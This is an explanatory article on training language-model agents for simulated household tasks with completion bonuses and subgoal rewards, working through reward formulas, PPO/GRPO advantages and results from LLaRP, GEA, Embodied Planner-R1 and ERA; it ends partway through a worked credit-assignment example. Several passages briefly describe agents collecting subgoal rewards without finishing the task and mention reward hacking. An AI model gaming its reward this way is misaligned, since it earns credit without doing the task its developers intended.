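# Completion bonuses and subgoal rewards in training language-model agents for household tasks

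## What are completion bonuses and subgoal rewards, and how do they train a household agent?

In reinforcement learning, a completion bonus is a reward that an agent receives once, when it finishes its whole task. A subgoal reward is a smaller reward for reaching an intermediate condition, such as gripping the apple that the robot must put in the fridge. Researchers often use the two together to train language-model agents for household tasks in simulated homes. These agents' actions come from a language model or from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

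In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the actions behind the better scores more likely. The designer has to write the scoring rule but not the correct actions. This is fairly easy for the completion bonus, since the apple is either in the fridge or not. Its drawback is that most steps earn no reward, which is why researchers call it "sparse". Subgoal rewards arrive more often and are called "dense", but they require more decisions. The designer has to choose which intermediate conditions count and how much reward each earns, and an agent may learn to collect these rewards without finishing the task. Many reward formulas also include a behaviour penalty, a small negative reward for an action that the simulator cannot execute.

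### One attempt at a task

An episode is one attempt at one task. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues at Apple (2023) use the instruction "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge".

The robot starts at a random spot in a furnished house. The agent receives the instruction as text, along with a 256-by-256-pixel image from a camera on the robot's head. It has no map or list of where things are, so it has to search for the apple. The model uses the instruction and the images so far to pick one of 70 skills, such as navigate(left counter), pick(apple) or open(fridge). One model response and the action it triggers make up a turn. In this system the response is only the choice of a skill, whereas many later agents write out some reasoning before naming the action.

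The simulator then checks whether the robot can carry out the skill. To pick up the apple, the robot must be close to it and holding nothing else, and the apple must not be inside a closed container. If these conditions are met, the simulator puts the apple in the gripper without simulating the grasp. Otherwise, nothing in the house changes and the action counts as invalid. Either way, the agent gets a new image and chooses again.

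A program also checks the goal condition, a fact about the simulated world that must be true for the task to be complete. Szot and colleagues write their goal conditions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation from automated planning that combines simple facts about objects with words such as "and", "not", "exists" and "for all". In the example, the condition is that some object is an apple and is in the fridge. The episode ends in success once this is true, and in failure if the agent hasn't achieved it within 32 turns. The program checks the state of the house and ignores the route, so an agent that searched half the kitchen first passes just like one that walked straight to the apple.

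### Policy, return and advantage

The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action. Here the policy is the trained model, which assigns a probability to every available action. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is usually written π(a|s). In a house with closed cupboards, the agent never sees the full situation, so the model bases these probabilities on the history of its observations.

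The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma (γ) per turn. Seen from turn *t*, it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 10 that is 31 turns away counts for about 7.3 now. With γ at 1, it counts for the full 10, and the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner unless the designer penalizes time in some other way.

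The advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Training uses the advantage instead of the raw return because some tasks are easier than others. An agent that already holds the apple in front of an open fridge will nearly always collect the bonus, so a high return from there is weak evidence that its last move was good.

Researchers evaluate the trained agent with two further measures. The completion rate, which most papers call success rate, is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole task. Partial completion is the share of a task's goal conditions that are met when the episode ends. If the task is to put away an apple, a pear and a banana and the agent puts away only two, partial completion is two thirds and the episode counts as a failure in the completion rate.

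Subgoals and goal conditions overlap but differ. "The apple is in the gripper" is a useful subgoal, yet it must be false at the end of a successful episode. An agent can therefore reach many subgoals without bringing the house any closer to the requested state. AI Habitat's *habitat.tasks.rearrange.multi_task.pddl_sensors*, a documentation page for a widely used simulation library, lists separate components for the two. One checks whether all the goal facts hold, another records whether the agent completed a given stage at any point in the episode, and a third gives a reward for completing a stage.

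### How PPO and GRPO use a reward

Two algorithms recur in this field, PPO and GRPO, and both rest on the same principle. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which training should move the model's parameters θ:

$$\text{direction} = \text{average over turns of}\;\; \hat{A}_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the change that would make action *a* more probable. The estimated advantage Â multiplies this term, and rewards affect the model only through Â. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative advantage makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

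Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let Â be the action's estimated advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposes to maximise the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that PPO in practice relies on a learned value function to estimate advantages. A value function, or critic, predicts the return still to come from the present situation. Suppose it predicts 8 before the agent picks up the apple. Picking it up brings a reward of 5, and the critic then predicts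 7. Ignoring the discount, the action was worth 5 + 7 − 8 = 4 more than expected. A step with no reward can also get credit if the critic's prediction rises after it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that a critic is typically as large as the policy model, so dropping it saves a good deal of memory. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. *CriticSearch* (2025) defines the advantage of attempt *i* for a search agent as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and assigns this value to every token of the attempt. Suppose the model attempts the apple task four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds once. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt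 gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group contributes nothing to learning, apart from a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. Because GRPO measures each attempt only against others in its group, practitioners often run it with far more attempts per prompt than other methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

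Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, multiplying every reward in the group by 100 leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages depend on the relative sizes of the completion bonus, the subgoal rewards and the penalties.

### The simulated homes

Nearly all of the experiments take place in a few environments.

- Habitat is an open-source platform from Meta's AI researchers that simulates robots in furnished interiors, and its second version hosts the apple task above.
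- AI2-THOR is a simulator of interactive rooms from the Allen Institute for AI; ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions inside it, has 8,055 tasks from seven templates by the count of Szot and colleagues.
- ALFWorld turns tasks of the ALFRED type into text, so that the agent reads a description of the room and types commands.
- EmbodiedBench, from 2025, gathers tasks for vision-language agents from several simulators, with versions of both ALFRED and Habitat tasks among them, and the developers of the agent ERA tested their own mix of rewards on it.

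All four simplify the physical work, at least for their household tasks. Their results mostly reflect the agent's choice of the next step and provide little evidence about whether a real gripper would hold the apple.

### The reward in LLaRP

The system that Szot and colleagues trained on the apple task is called LLaRP (Large Language model Reinforcement Learning Policy). It is an early example, from October 2023, and its reward formula is short enough to work through by hand. At each turn the agent receives

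$$r_t = 10\,S_t + 5\,U_t - 0.1\,I_t - 0.01$$

S is 1 if the agent succeeds in that turn, U is 1 if it reaches a subgoal, and I is 1 if it takes an invalid action. Otherwise, each is 0. So the agent gets 10 when the goal condition becomes true, 5 when it reaches a subgoal, and −0.1 for an invalid action. The last term is a slack penalty that subtracts 0.01 every turn so that faster solutions score higher.

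Szot and colleagues had too many training instructions (150,000) to write subgoals by hand, so they used a planner to find the subgoals. It is a STRIPS planner, a classical type in which every action has preconditions and effects and the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. It starts from the full PDDL description of the episode, which includes the position of every object. The researchers first used the planner to filter the episodes. If it ran out of time, or its solution took more than 32 skills, they removed the episode as unsolvable. The published code, *ml-llarp*, includes a script that deletes such episodes. The researchers then took the subgoals for each remaining episode from the planner's solution. For the apple task, the subgoals they name are picking up the apple and, where necessary, opening the fridge.

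Szot and colleagues reject training the agent to copy the planner's optimal action sequence because the planner uses information that the agent lacks. They call such a planner an "impossibly good" expert, a term from earlier work by Walsman and colleagues. If the apple is on the left counter, the plan begins with navigate(left counter), even though the robot's first camera image may not show where the apple is. An agent that copies such plans learns to go straight to one place, and it sees no examples of looking in one place, finding nothing and trying another. By contrast, the agent can reach the subgoal "the apple is in the gripper" by any route, including a long search, and still collect the 5 points.

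The table below adds up the rewards from a hypothetical episode in which the agent makes one mistake and then finishes the task. The calculation assumes that the agent is rewarded once for each of the two named subgoals and receives only the completion bonus for the final placement. Szot and colleagues do not specify either point.

| Turn | Action | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | navigate(brown table) | no apple there | −0.01 |
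| 2 | pick(apple) | invalid, no apple within reach | −0.11 |
| 3 | navigate(left counter) | apple in view | −0.01 |
| 4 | pick(apple) | subgoal reached | 4.99 |
| 5 | navigate(fridge) | robot at the fridge | −0.01 |
| 6 | open(fridge) | subgoal reached | 4.99 |
| 7 | place(fridge) | goal condition true | 9.99 |
| | | **Sum without discount** | **19.83** |

Suppose the agent does the same in the first six turns but then wanders around with the apple until the 32-turn limit. It keeps the 10 points for the two subgoals, but loses 0.1 for the invalid action and 0.32 from the slack penalty over 32 turns, which leaves 9.58. If it had never gone to the fridge, it would have ended with 4.58. If it had only walked around aimlessly for 32 turns, with no invalid actions, it would have ended with −0.32.

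By this count, the half-finished episode earns 48% of what the finished one earns but adds nothing to the completion rate. Finishing earns another 10.25 points, 10 from the bonus and 0.25 from the turns saved. The penalties are so small that an agent would need 50 invalid actions, more than an episode allows, to cancel one subgoal reward. Finishing earns the most in this example, but whether that holds for a given formula depends on how many subgoals a task has and whether the agent can collect them more than once.

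The labels "sparse" and "dense" are relative, so a reward's formula is a better guide than its label. In the same paper, Szot and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent learns from "only sparse rewards", but list the same reward as dense in their comparison of benchmarks. Rewards for two subgoals in seven turns are sparse compared with a reward for every centimetre that a hand moves towards an object, but dense compared with ALFRED, which they list as giving a reward for success only.

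### What LLaRP achieved

LLaRP combines LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with a separate vision model, and training leaves both unchanged. Szot and colleagues use a version of PPO that runs on many processors to train only the small networks that connect these models to the images and to the 70 skills. The network that outputs the action also estimates the value that PPO needs.

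After training, LLaRP completed 99% of episodes with instructions from the training set and 96% with the same instructions in new houses. Across nine sets of unseen instructions, it averaged 42%. It completed 92% of episodes with rephrased instructions and 95% with new objects, but only 26% when the instruction described an object by its appearance ("round red fruit"). For instructions of the form "put all the apples in the fridge", the rate was close to zero. In a harder variant, where an invalid action ends the episode and the agent has to declare that it is done, the average was 28%.

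The drop from 99% to 42% is better explained by language than by reward. The agent receives no reward during testing, and it had clearly learned to finish familiar tasks. Many of the failures that Szot and colleagues describe begin before the agent reaches any subgoal. When told to clean up a spill, for example, it walks from one piece of furniture to the next and never picks anything up. One failure does resemble partial completion, because the agent moves only two of three objects. But the training instructions never asked for more than two, so the cause may be the unfamiliar task length rather than the subgoal rewards.

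These numbers also do not show that the subgoal rewards helped, because the experiments compare models while keeping the reward the same. An older type of recurrent network, which took in the instruction through a different language model (Flan-T5), reached 25% on the unseen instructions. A version of LLaRP that kept the pretrained vision model but replaced LLaMA-7B with a smaller network trained from scratch reached 17% and needed about 500 million steps of experience, while LLaRP needed fewer than 100 million. These comparisons support the claim that a pretrained language model helps an agent learn more from the same reward. Measuring what the 5 points per subgoal contribute would require training LLaRP again without them, and Szot and colleagues do not report such a run.

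The LLaRP paper compares reward-based training with imitation. The researchers collected demonstrations from a fully trained LLaRP, which had to search for objects like any other agent, and trained a second copy on them. With equal numbers of episodes and demonstrations, reinforcement learning always gave the higher completion rate, and the margin was largest when data was scarce. This is some evidence that an agent learns more from the mixed reward than from a set of good examples, but it does not separate the effect of the completion bonus from that of the subgoal rewards.

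### The same reward in a later agent

In December 2024, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues presented GEA, a single vision-language model for robot arms, video games, phone interfaces and household tasks, in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*. For the household tasks they reused LLaRP's environment, with its completion reward, subgoal rewards, slack penalty and limit of 32 turns. They set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so a bonus of 10 earned on the last possible turn is worth 9.69 at the start. Discounting therefore takes about 0.3 points from a slow agent, and the slack penalty takes roughly the same amount if it kept its old value of 0.01. Both are small compared with a bonus of 10, so neither gives the agent much reason to finish quickly.

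GEA's training had two stages. The model first learned by imitation from 2.2 million successful trajectories, including 150,000 from the LLaRP policy, one for each training instruction. After this stage, it completed 15.5% of the unseen household instructions. The second stage added PPO in three environments at once, one of them the household tasks, and continued the imitation training with a weight of 0.1. The model then completed 50.0% of the unseen household instructions.

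This is a large gain, and practice with rewards probably accounts for much of it, because average performance on tasks outside the three PPO environments hardly changed (69.5 to 70.5). But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula. Szot and colleagues tried no version with the completion bonus alone, and they also increased the number of past observations the model could see, from three in the imitation stage to 16 for the household tasks in the second stage, because the agent has to remember where it has already looked.

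## Can an agent learn from the completion bonus alone?

An agent can learn from the completion bonus alone, but only if it already finishes some of its tasks before training. An agent that never finishes a task gets the same reward for every attempt, so training has no better attempts to reinforce. LLaRP and GEA also earned subgoal rewards, so their results cannot show how well the bonus works by itself. Other researchers have since trained agents on the bonus alone.

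### The exploration problem in numbers

Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent must get all five right but gets each one right only 30% of the time. It finishes 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of its attempts, or about 1 in 400, but reaches the first subgoal in 30% of them. At 80% per step, it finishes about a third of its attempts. Real tasks are usually easier to finish because an agent can often retry a failed step, but the chances of completing each step still multiply.

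| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts that reach the first subgoal | Attempts that finish | Groups of eight in which no attempt finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.24% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 1.0% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 7.8% | 52% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 4% |

The last column matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. This happens in 92% of groups at a completion rate of 1%, but in only 17% at a rate of 20%.

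A low completion rate slows GRPO down, but learning from the bonus stops completely only when the rate is zero. In a batch of 128 groups of eight attempts, about 10 groups contain a success when the completion rate is 1%, compared with about 107 when it is 20%. But a lone success in a group gets a large advantage, 2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. PPO also can't learn from the bonus when the rate is zero, because a critic that has only seen rewards of zero learns to predict zero everywhere, so no action turns out better than expected.

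Subgoal rewards can get an agent past this point. If the agent succeeds at each step 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that reached the first subgoal, and nearly all of those groups also contain one that didn't. Training can therefore make the first step more reliable. Once the agent always gets it right, its completion rate rises from 0.24% to 0.81%. Mastering the second step raises the rate to 2.7%, and mastering the third raises it to 9%. By then, the agent earns the completion bonus often enough to learn from it.

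*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a run that failed in this way. The task was far too hard for the starting model, so every attempt in every group failed and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. The account lists three remedies, which are an easier task, a curriculum that gradually raises the difficulty, and a check before training that the attempts within a group earn different rewards.

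### Embodied Planner-R1

The best-known case for the bonus alone in household tasks is Embodied Planner-R1. Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, without any demonstrations. They used two text environments. One was ALFWorld. The other was ScienceWorld, in which the agent carries out simple science experiments in about ten connected rooms, including a kitchen and a greenhouse. Their method has three components:

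- **Group rollout.** The program makes several copies of the same task in the same starting state, and the model attempts each copy separately. Every training step used 128 tasks with five attempts each, and an attempt could last up to 30 turns.
- **Completion reward.** An attempt earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. There are no subgoal rewards, no penalties for invalid actions and no rewards for correct formatting.
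- **Interactive Policy Optimization (IPO).** This is a variant of GRPO for tasks with many turns. It calculates advantages as GRPO does, but it forms the probability ratio between the new and old policies over a whole response, the written thought together with the action.

The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and after three other kinds of training. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to copy expert attempts, NAT also trains it on failed attempts, and ETO trains it on pairs of better and worse attempts. "Seen" tasks take place in rooms from the training set, and "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms.

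| Model or training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 30.0% | 32.1% | 28.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 58.6% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 80.7% | 79.1% | 68.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NAT | 63.6% | 66.4% | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ETO | 84.3% | 79.9% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| Embodied Planner-R1 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 83.7% | 76.2% |

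The trained agent completed almost every ALFWorld task. Its success rates correspond to one failure in the 140 seen tasks and five in the 134 unseen tasks, using the test-set sizes given in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026). Even on two-object tasks, of which the untrained model completed about a fifth, the trained agent completed 96% in seen rooms and all of them in unseen rooms.

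The agent also learned to avoid invalid actions without a direct penalty for them. In ScienceWorld, it nearly stopped making them after 50 training steps, and the average attempt shrank from about 20 actions to 12.5. A likely reason is the 30-turn limit. An agent that wastes fewer turns finishes more often, so the successful attempts that training reinforces tend to contain fewer mistakes.

Fei and colleagues chose such a simple reward because they think that fewer human assumptions leave less room for reward hacking and more room for exploration. None of their reported experiments used subgoal rewards, so this argument is untested. The results show that the bonus was enough for this model, but not that it worked better than a mixed reward would have.

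The conditions for learning from the bonus were also good, because the untrained model already completed 31% of ALFWorld tasks on average. If every task had that completion rate, all five attempts would fail in only 16% of groups. At ScienceWorld's average of 22%, the share would be 29%. The true shares were probably somewhat higher, because some tasks are much harder than others, but a large part of each batch was useful from the first step.

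Fei and colleagues had also designed their prompt to raise this starting rate. It lists the available actions and explains, for example, that the agent can hold only one object at a time and that the message "Nothing happens" means an action was invalid. In the appendix, they write that this kind of prompt makes the model much more likely to produce the first successful attempts. The prompt therefore partly served the same purpose as demonstrations or subgoal rewards in other systems.

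ScienceWorld ran in an "easy" mode, in which the agent can teleport to any room, containers are already open and flower pots water themselves. Tasks therefore take fewer steps, so a model is more likely to finish them by chance. The agent still learned in the normal mode, but the extra steps slowed it down. It needed nearly 100 training steps to reach an average reward of 0.6, about twice as many as in the easy mode, and eventually levelled off at about 0.82, compared with 0.88 in the easy mode.

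Both environments are text only, so the agent never has to recognize a mug in a camera image. Agents that work from images have more ways to fail before they finish a task, so these results are weak evidence about whether the completion bonus alone would be enough for them.

### Later work with a completion reward

ALFWorld rewards an agent only for completing the task, whereas ScienceWorld also gives scores for partial progress, so using a pure completion bonus in ScienceWorld means discarding those scores. *State2State* (2026) describes a reward that counts a full score of 100 as 1 and anything lower as 0. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) also gives a single reward at the end of each attempt, but it is not a completion bonus because its size depends on the proportion of subgoals the agent completed. Two failed attempts can therefore earn different rewards, so a group of failures can still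 contribute to learning.

The same distinction makes the ScienceWorld results of Embodied Planner-R1 harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues call them completion rates in one place and cumulative reward in another, and the two could differ when tasks give partial scores.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, used only a completion bonus in both environments: 1 if the agent completed the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. A warm-up stage first brought their smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to success rates of 27.0% on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld. Standard PPO then raised these rates to 63.5% and 39.3%. The agent again learned from the bonus alone, though it still failed most ScienceWorld tasks.

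Their own method, WM-PPO, reached 87.5% and 52.9% with a similar amount of real interaction and the same reward. It gets more information from the bonus by using PPO's critic in a new way, to compare several possible actions at each step. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually succeed. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and a second model, trained to simulate the environment, predicts the observation that would follow each one. The critic then estimates the chance of success from each predicted state. Training favours the actions with the better estimates, even though the agent carries out only one of them. Once trained, the agent needs neither the critic nor the second model.

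Gao and colleagues tested whether the critic could do this job by having it choose among four proposed actions after seeing the real result of each. The agent completed 70.4% of ALFWorld tasks this way, compared with 56.9% when it took the action proposed most often. The critic ranked only 57% of all pairs of actions correctly and was unreliable when the two actions were similarly good. But it correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had led to success in all three follow-up attempts and the other in none.

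These experiments show that a reward at the end of an attempt can guide the steps before it. But the critic in this test came from a training run in which the agent already completed 53.6% of tasks. A critic trained without any successful attempts has no basis for distinguishing promising states from hopeless ones, so WM-PPO is unlikely to help a model that initially completes no tasks.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports a different experience in ALFWorld, where an agent earned 1 for completing the task and partial credit for some incomplete attempts. It received 0.03 for only picking something up, 0.25 for picking it up and placing it, and 0.35 if it also heated, cooled or cleaned the object in between. It lost 0.05 if it took ten or more actions without trying to take or move anything. The paper calls this shaping "necessary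 for small models" such as LFM-2.5 and Qwen3, which otherwise tended to look around and interact with things without making progress on the task.

This fits the arithmetic, because a model that only looks around never earns the bonus. But "necessary" is too strong as a general rule for small models, since the Qwen3 model that Gao and colleagues trained learned the same environment from the bonus alone, after a warm-up had brought it to 27%. A model's behavior before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than its size.

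### A model that starts at zero

*ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. The ERA agent, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, normally trains first on demonstrations and other prepared examples, then with reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, it completed 0% of tasks both before and after training, on household tasks from camera images (EB-ALFRED) and on simulated robot-arm tasks (EB-Manipulation).

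The base model was probably rewarded for more than completing the task. For the household tasks, Chen and colleagues define the second-stage reward as 4 for completing the task, 1 for each new subgoal and −0.5 for each invalid action. They don't separately state the reward for the run without fine-tuning, but they mention no other reward for it. If that run used the same formula, the base model could earn subgoal rewards, but these didn't help.

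One explanation is that the model reached no subgoals, or too few to make a difference. A subgoal reward, like a completion bonus, has no effect until an agent earns it. The penalties could still have given the model a signal, because an attempt with ten invalid actions scores worse than one with five. But this only teaches an agent to choose actions that the simulator can execute, and it can do that for 30 turns without making any progress. Chen and colleagues report only completion rates for this run, so we can't tell how far the model got.

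The run may also have been too short. The main household experiment used 15 rounds of training with 50 parallel simulators, or about 750 attempts if each simulator ran one attempt per round. Embodied Planner-R1 made 640 attempts in a single training step. If the base model's true completion rate was 0.1%, it would have completed a task less than once on average in 750 attempts. The mixed reward was not enough for this model within ERA's training budget, but more training might have worked.

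Demonstrations made a much larger difference. After fine-tuning on 913 recorded attempts, the same 3B model completed 59.3% of household tasks of the seen kinds and 32.0% of those of the unseen kinds. Reinforcement learning then raised these rates to 64.0% and 36.0%. Most of the progress from zero therefore came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved a model that could already finish tasks. But the completion bonus alone did not improve a version of the model with more preparation, which completed 47% of tasks of the unseen kinds before reinforcement learning and 46% after. The mixed reward did improve it.

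Other agents have also failed with the bonus alone. In Ask-to-Act, a household task in which the agent has to ask its user clarifying questions, training with only the bonus led to a completion rate of 0%.

### Mixing in easier tasks

A model that never finishes the tasks it should learn may still finish easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this idea on a puzzle in which a model has to find a path through a star-shaped network. The puzzle is unrelated to household tasks, but its difficulty is easy to control. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes each lead out from the centre. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved this version.

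Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the hard version: a form of GRPO, two methods that give credit to individual steps, and one that encourages varied attempts. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked on an easy version with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. They then used the GRPO variant to train the model on an equal mix of the hard puzzle and one with five branches of five nodes. The model learned to solve the hard puzzle with a completion reward alone.

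Subgoal rewards might still work where the two step-by-step methods failed. Those methods score a step by whether further attempts from that point succeed more often than before, so if no attempt ever succeeds, every step scores zero. A household simulator can check whether the apple is clean and reward the agent for cleaning it, even if the agent has never finished the task.

In one follow-up experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model, which could solve about 65% of the hard puzzles, to score the weaker model's steps. About half of the steps got a nonzero score, yet the weaker model still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that the stronger model's approach to the puzzle was too different from the weaker model's. If so, frequent rewards are not enough when they don't match what the learner can do next.

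The easier tasks also have to require the skill that the hard task needs. When the easy puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never to backtrack. Mixing in either kind of easy puzzle didn't help the model solve the hard one, and the average training reward stayed at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and failed the rest.

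Something similar may have happened in Embodied Planner-R1. The untrained model completed 0% of the classification tasks in ScienceWorld but 86% of the chemistry tasks in seen rooms. After training on the full mix with only a completion bonus, it completed 95% of the classification tasks. On electricity tasks, it went from 0% to about 80%. Fei and colleagues tested each task only once, so the true starting rates may have been slightly above zero, and they did not train on the hard categories alone. But plausibly, the agent learned to move around, find objects and avoid invalid actions on tasks it could already finish, then used these skills to complete its first tasks in the other categories. If so, an agent can learn a kind of task it never completes at first, as long as the training set also contains related tasks that it sometimes completes.

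### An early example of subgoal rewards

Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) showed in *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models* how much subgoals can help when an agent almost never earns the completion reward by chance. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack coloured objects. In the hardest task, Triple Stack, the arm had to stack three objects. The best solution takes four steps, but an agent acting at random needs more than a million steps on average to earn a single reward. It needs about a thousand steps to stack two objects and only about ten to grasp one.

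The researchers gave the task description to a language model, FLAN-T5, which split it into subgoals such as "The robot is grasping the red object". CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then checked the camera images for signs that the agent had reached a subgoal. If it found them, the system saved the attempt up to that moment, and the agent trained by imitating the saved attempts. The subgoal rewards determined which attempts the agent copied and were not added to a return.

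The baseline agent learned only from the environment's reward for a finished stack. In the published results for Triple Stack, it had not received any reward, while the agent with subgoals was improving quickly. This is compatible with ERA's result, though the two seem opposed, because the robot arm could grasp an object by chance after about ten steps and so started collecting subgoal rewards almost immediately. When Di Palo and colleagues suggest that their method could handle harder tasks, they explicitly assume that the agent will keep coming across subgoals as it explores.

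The system is a forerunner of today's language-model agents, so its results are only indirect evidence about them. Language models set the subgoals and checked the images, but a separate network, trained from scratch, chose the actions. A pretrained model like the one in Embodied Planner-R1 starts with some knowledge of how to put a pencil on a dresser, so it relies less on succeeding by chance.

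### The starting completion rate

Whether the bonus alone can work depends first on how often the starting model finishes tasks by itself. But ERA's result on unseen household tasks shows that a good starting rate doesn't guarantee a gain. The number of rewards in a task is a less reliable guide. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a study of subgoals that earn no reward, found that adding rewards to a task could lower the success rate. The distance between a subgoal and the corresponding reward also strongly affected what the agent learned.

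ERA provides some direct evidence that the starting point matters. Chen and colleagues prepared the 3B model with several sets of examples and compared its completion rates before and after reinforcement learning. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. Some correlation is expected, since a model that starts higher needs less improvement to end up higher. The comparison also covers only a few versions of one model. Still, reinforcement learning did not close the gap between the well-prepared and poorly prepared versions.

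Developers can measure the starting completion rate before they choose a reward, but a small test can be misleading. A model with a true completion rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of failing 300 attempts in a row, so developers need roughly 300 straight failures to be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%. They also have to measure the rate separately for each kind of task, because a model with a good average may still never succeed at one kind.

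In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, models that initially completed about 20% to 31% of tasks learned from the completion bonus alone, although their final rates ranged from 39% to 98%. A model that completes none needs demonstrations, related tasks that it can sometimes finish, or subgoals that it already reaches by chance. The evidence is weakest for starting rates of a few percent, because none of these household experiments tested a whole training set at that level. Judging by the arithmetic, the bonus can still work there, but most attempts will be wasted.

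## How do subgoal rewards change which actions get credit?

Subgoal rewards credit the turns that led up to each subgoal the agent reaches, even when the attempt as a whole fails. A completion bonus alone credits every turn of a successful attempt and no turn of a failed one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns were responsible for a result. It is separate from exploration, which concerns whether the agent ever reaches a reward.

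Attempts usually mix good and bad steps. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in training on ALFWorld, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts made no real progress, while about 22% of the steps in failed attempts did. If every step in an attempt gets the same credit, based on whether the attempt succeeded, training reinforces the useless steps in successful attempts and discourages the useful steps in failed ones. This can still work in the long run, because useful actions appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones do, but the agent needs many attempts before the difference shows.

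### Credit per turn

PPO usually calculates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Chen and colleagues apply it to whole turns in ERA. The first step is to calculate a temporal-difference residual for each turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

- *x* with index *t* is the model's input at turn *t*: the instruction, the current image and the history.
- *V* is the critic's prediction of the return still to come from that input. After the last turn, *V* is zero.
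- *r* is the reward for the turn, including any subgoal reward or penalty.
- *γ* is the discount factor.

The residual δ is positive if the turn went better than the critic predicted. The advantage then adds up the residuals of this turn and all later ones, up to the last turn *T*:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here *l* counts the turns from *t* onwards, and λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much later residuals count. With λ at 0, a turn gets only its own residual, so its credit depends heavily on the critic. With λ at 1, the advantage equals the discounted return from turn *t* onwards minus the critic's prediction, so it depends more on how the rest of the attempt happened to go. ERA sets both γ and λ to 0.99, so each further turn multiplies a residual by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

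### A worked example

Suppose the critic is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, so the residuals equal the rewards. The table uses ERA's rewards for household tasks, 4 for completing the task and 1 for a new subgoal, and leaves out penalties.

| Turn | Success at turn 20, bonus only | Failure, no subgoal rewards | Failure, one subgoal at turn 6 | Success at turn 20, one subgoal at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
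| 1 | 2.73 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 3.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| 7 | 3.08 | 0 | 0 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

In the successful run with only a completion bonus, credit rises steadily from 2.73 to 4.00, regardless of what the agent does. If it spends turns 8 to 12 walking to the bathroom and back with the apple, those turns get between 3.1 and 3.4. That is more than it gets for picking up the apple at turn 6, because the detour comes later.

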